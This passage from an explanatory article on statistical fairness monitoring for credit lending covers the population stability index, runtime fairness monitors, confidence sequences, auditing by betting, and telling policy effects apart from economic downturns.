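In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested which changes a monitor can detect during the "blind period", the wait for outcomes. The test used about 590,000 card transactions from a fraud dataset and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The monitor detected every change that altered the mix of transactions. It never detected changes that affected which transactions were fraudulent but left the mix the same, and no method that uses only the mix could. The lending equivalent is the downturn above, in which the same people apply with the same scores but repay less often.

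Lenders often summarise a change in scores with the population stability index. For each score band, they multiply the change in its share of applicants by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then add up the results. By convention, they treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift, though Solozobov notes that this threshold has little theoretical basis. In the two-round example, the index for all applicants together is only 0.02, because group B makes up 80% of them and its scores barely changed. For group A alone, it is 1.1. A lender should therefore calculate the index separately for each group.

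### A confidence interval at each review

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, built a monitor that estimates the difference between two groups' mean credit scores after every decision. Old observations are out of date because loans have since changed people's scores. The monitor corrects for this in each group:

current mean ≈ average of (observed score − total shift before that observation) + total shift to date

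The shift is how much the group's repaid and defaulted loans have changed its mean. Subtracting it from each observation makes the observations comparable with the starting mean, and adding the total shift to their average brings that average up to date. In simulated lending, the monitor's intervals matched the true difference throughout.

The monitor assumes that the lender sees repayment immediately and knows exactly how much each repayment or default changes a score. Its intervals are also wide. With scores from 300 to 850 and an error limit of 0.05, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 33 points for 10,000 applicants per group. Monitors that assume less can need far more data. In a lending example in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023), the monitor could not observe everything that influenced the outcome, and its interval still covered every possible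 value after about 700 million steps.

For most lenders, a yearly review of applicants whose outcomes have just become available is more practical. The lender is evaluating the policy it used, so it needs no importance weights. It subtracts A's mean gain from B's and allows 1.96 standard errors on either side, using the same standard error as the direct test of a new policy. With 2,000 applicants from A and 8,000 from B, that standard error was 1.5 points, so the margin is 2.9 points. The lender should keep the sign of the difference to see which group is behind, and should check whether the interval lies between −ε and ε.

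### Correcting for repeated looks

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true gap at one review. Over ten yearly reviews of different applicants, the chance of at least one miss is 40%. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that ordinary intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen in advance, so a lender can't keep checking and act on the first alarming result. The two possible guarantees are:

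One review: for each t, Pr(interval t contains gap t) ≥ 1 − δ

All reviews: Pr(for every t, interval t contains gap t) ≥ 1 − δ

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor has only the first guarantee. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* offers both kinds of bound for approval decisions.

A lender that plans ten reviews can get the second guarantee by allowing an error of 0.005 at each, which widens the margin in the example from 2.9 points to 4.2. If it doesn't know how many reviews there will be, it can allow δ/2 at the first, δ/4 at the second and so on, which never total more than δ. But by the fifth review, the margin is 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96. A lender that wants to check after every new outcome needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals built to satisfy the second guarantee. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the user can stop at any time, for reasons that depend on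 the data, without losing control of the error rate.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use an imaginary gambler who bets that the system is unfair. The gambler starts with a stake of 1, and each new pair of people, one from each group, multiplies it. For a tolerance of 5 points, the multiplier could be

1 + 0.001 × (B's gain − A's gain − 5)

If B's true lead is 5 points or less, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A second bet tests for a lead by A. The lender raises an alarm when either stake reaches 40, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however often it checks. If B's true lead were 15 points and gains had a standard deviation of 60, the first stake would typically reach 40 after about 580 pairs.

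Chugg and colleagues tested the method by comparing models' predictions on credit default, US census and insurance data. A lender can also apply it to later outcomes as they arrive. The method can show that a policy breaks the limit, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the policy meets it. To show that, the lender needs an interval that lies entirely within the tolerance.

### When to retrain or withdraw a policy

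The lender should decide how it will respond before it sees the first results. With a tolerance of 5 points, an interval from −2 to 4 is a reason to keep the policy. An interval from 2 to 8 is inconclusive, so the lender should collect more outcomes and not claim to meet the limit. An interval from 6 to 12 shows a breach, and the lender should retrain.

Harm to borrowers calls for a faster response. If a group's mean gain is clearly below its floor, or loans in some band are clearly lowering scores, the lender should stop making those loans while it works on a replacement policy. It shouldn't automatically return to its previous policy, which may have a larger gap. A shift in one group's scores, a rise in missed payments or a change in loan terms is enough reason to re-estimate the effects without waiting two years for final outcomes.

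If a lender retrains every year but measures outcomes after two, the lender's results always come from a policy it has already replaced. It can use importance weights to estimate the current policy's outcomes from those results, or keep a small random share of applicants on one policy for the full two years.

### Telling a policy effect from an economic shock

That random share also helps separate a policy's effects from the economy's. Suppose the four-band lender adopts the equal-gains policy but keeps some applicants, chosen at random from both groups, on its old policy with no limit. A downturn affects applicants under both policies. The table shows mean gains before and after every chance of repayment falls by 10 percentage points, with scores otherwise unchanged.

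| Policy and conditions | Mean gain, A | Mean gain, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, normal | 21.0 | 37.9 | 16.9 |
| Old policy, downturn | 12.0 | 22.1 | 10.1 |
| Equal gains, normal | 26.6 | 26.6 | 0 |
| Equal gains, downturn | 10.9 | 17.0 | 6.1 |

Without the comparison, the lender would see A's mean gain fall by almost 16 points under the new policy and might blame the policy for all of it. The old policy's results show that A would have lost 9 points anyway. But A now does 1.1 points worse under the new policy than under the old one, because people in its 75% band have only a 65% chance of repaying and their loans lower their scores on average. The lender should stop those loans, even though the downturn made them harmful.

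The gap alone would have favoured the new policy, since it is still smaller there. The lender therefore has to compare each group's mean gain under the two policies as well as the two gaps. This takes a lot of data. With 1,000 applicants from each group on each policy and a standard deviation of 60 points, the margin of error is 7.4 points for the difference between the two gaps and 5.3 points for the difference in A's mean gain. A lender of that size could not detect the 1.1-point loss from the averages. It would be more likely to notice the problem by tracking repayment in the 75% band, where a fall from 75% to 65% shows up after a few hundred loans.
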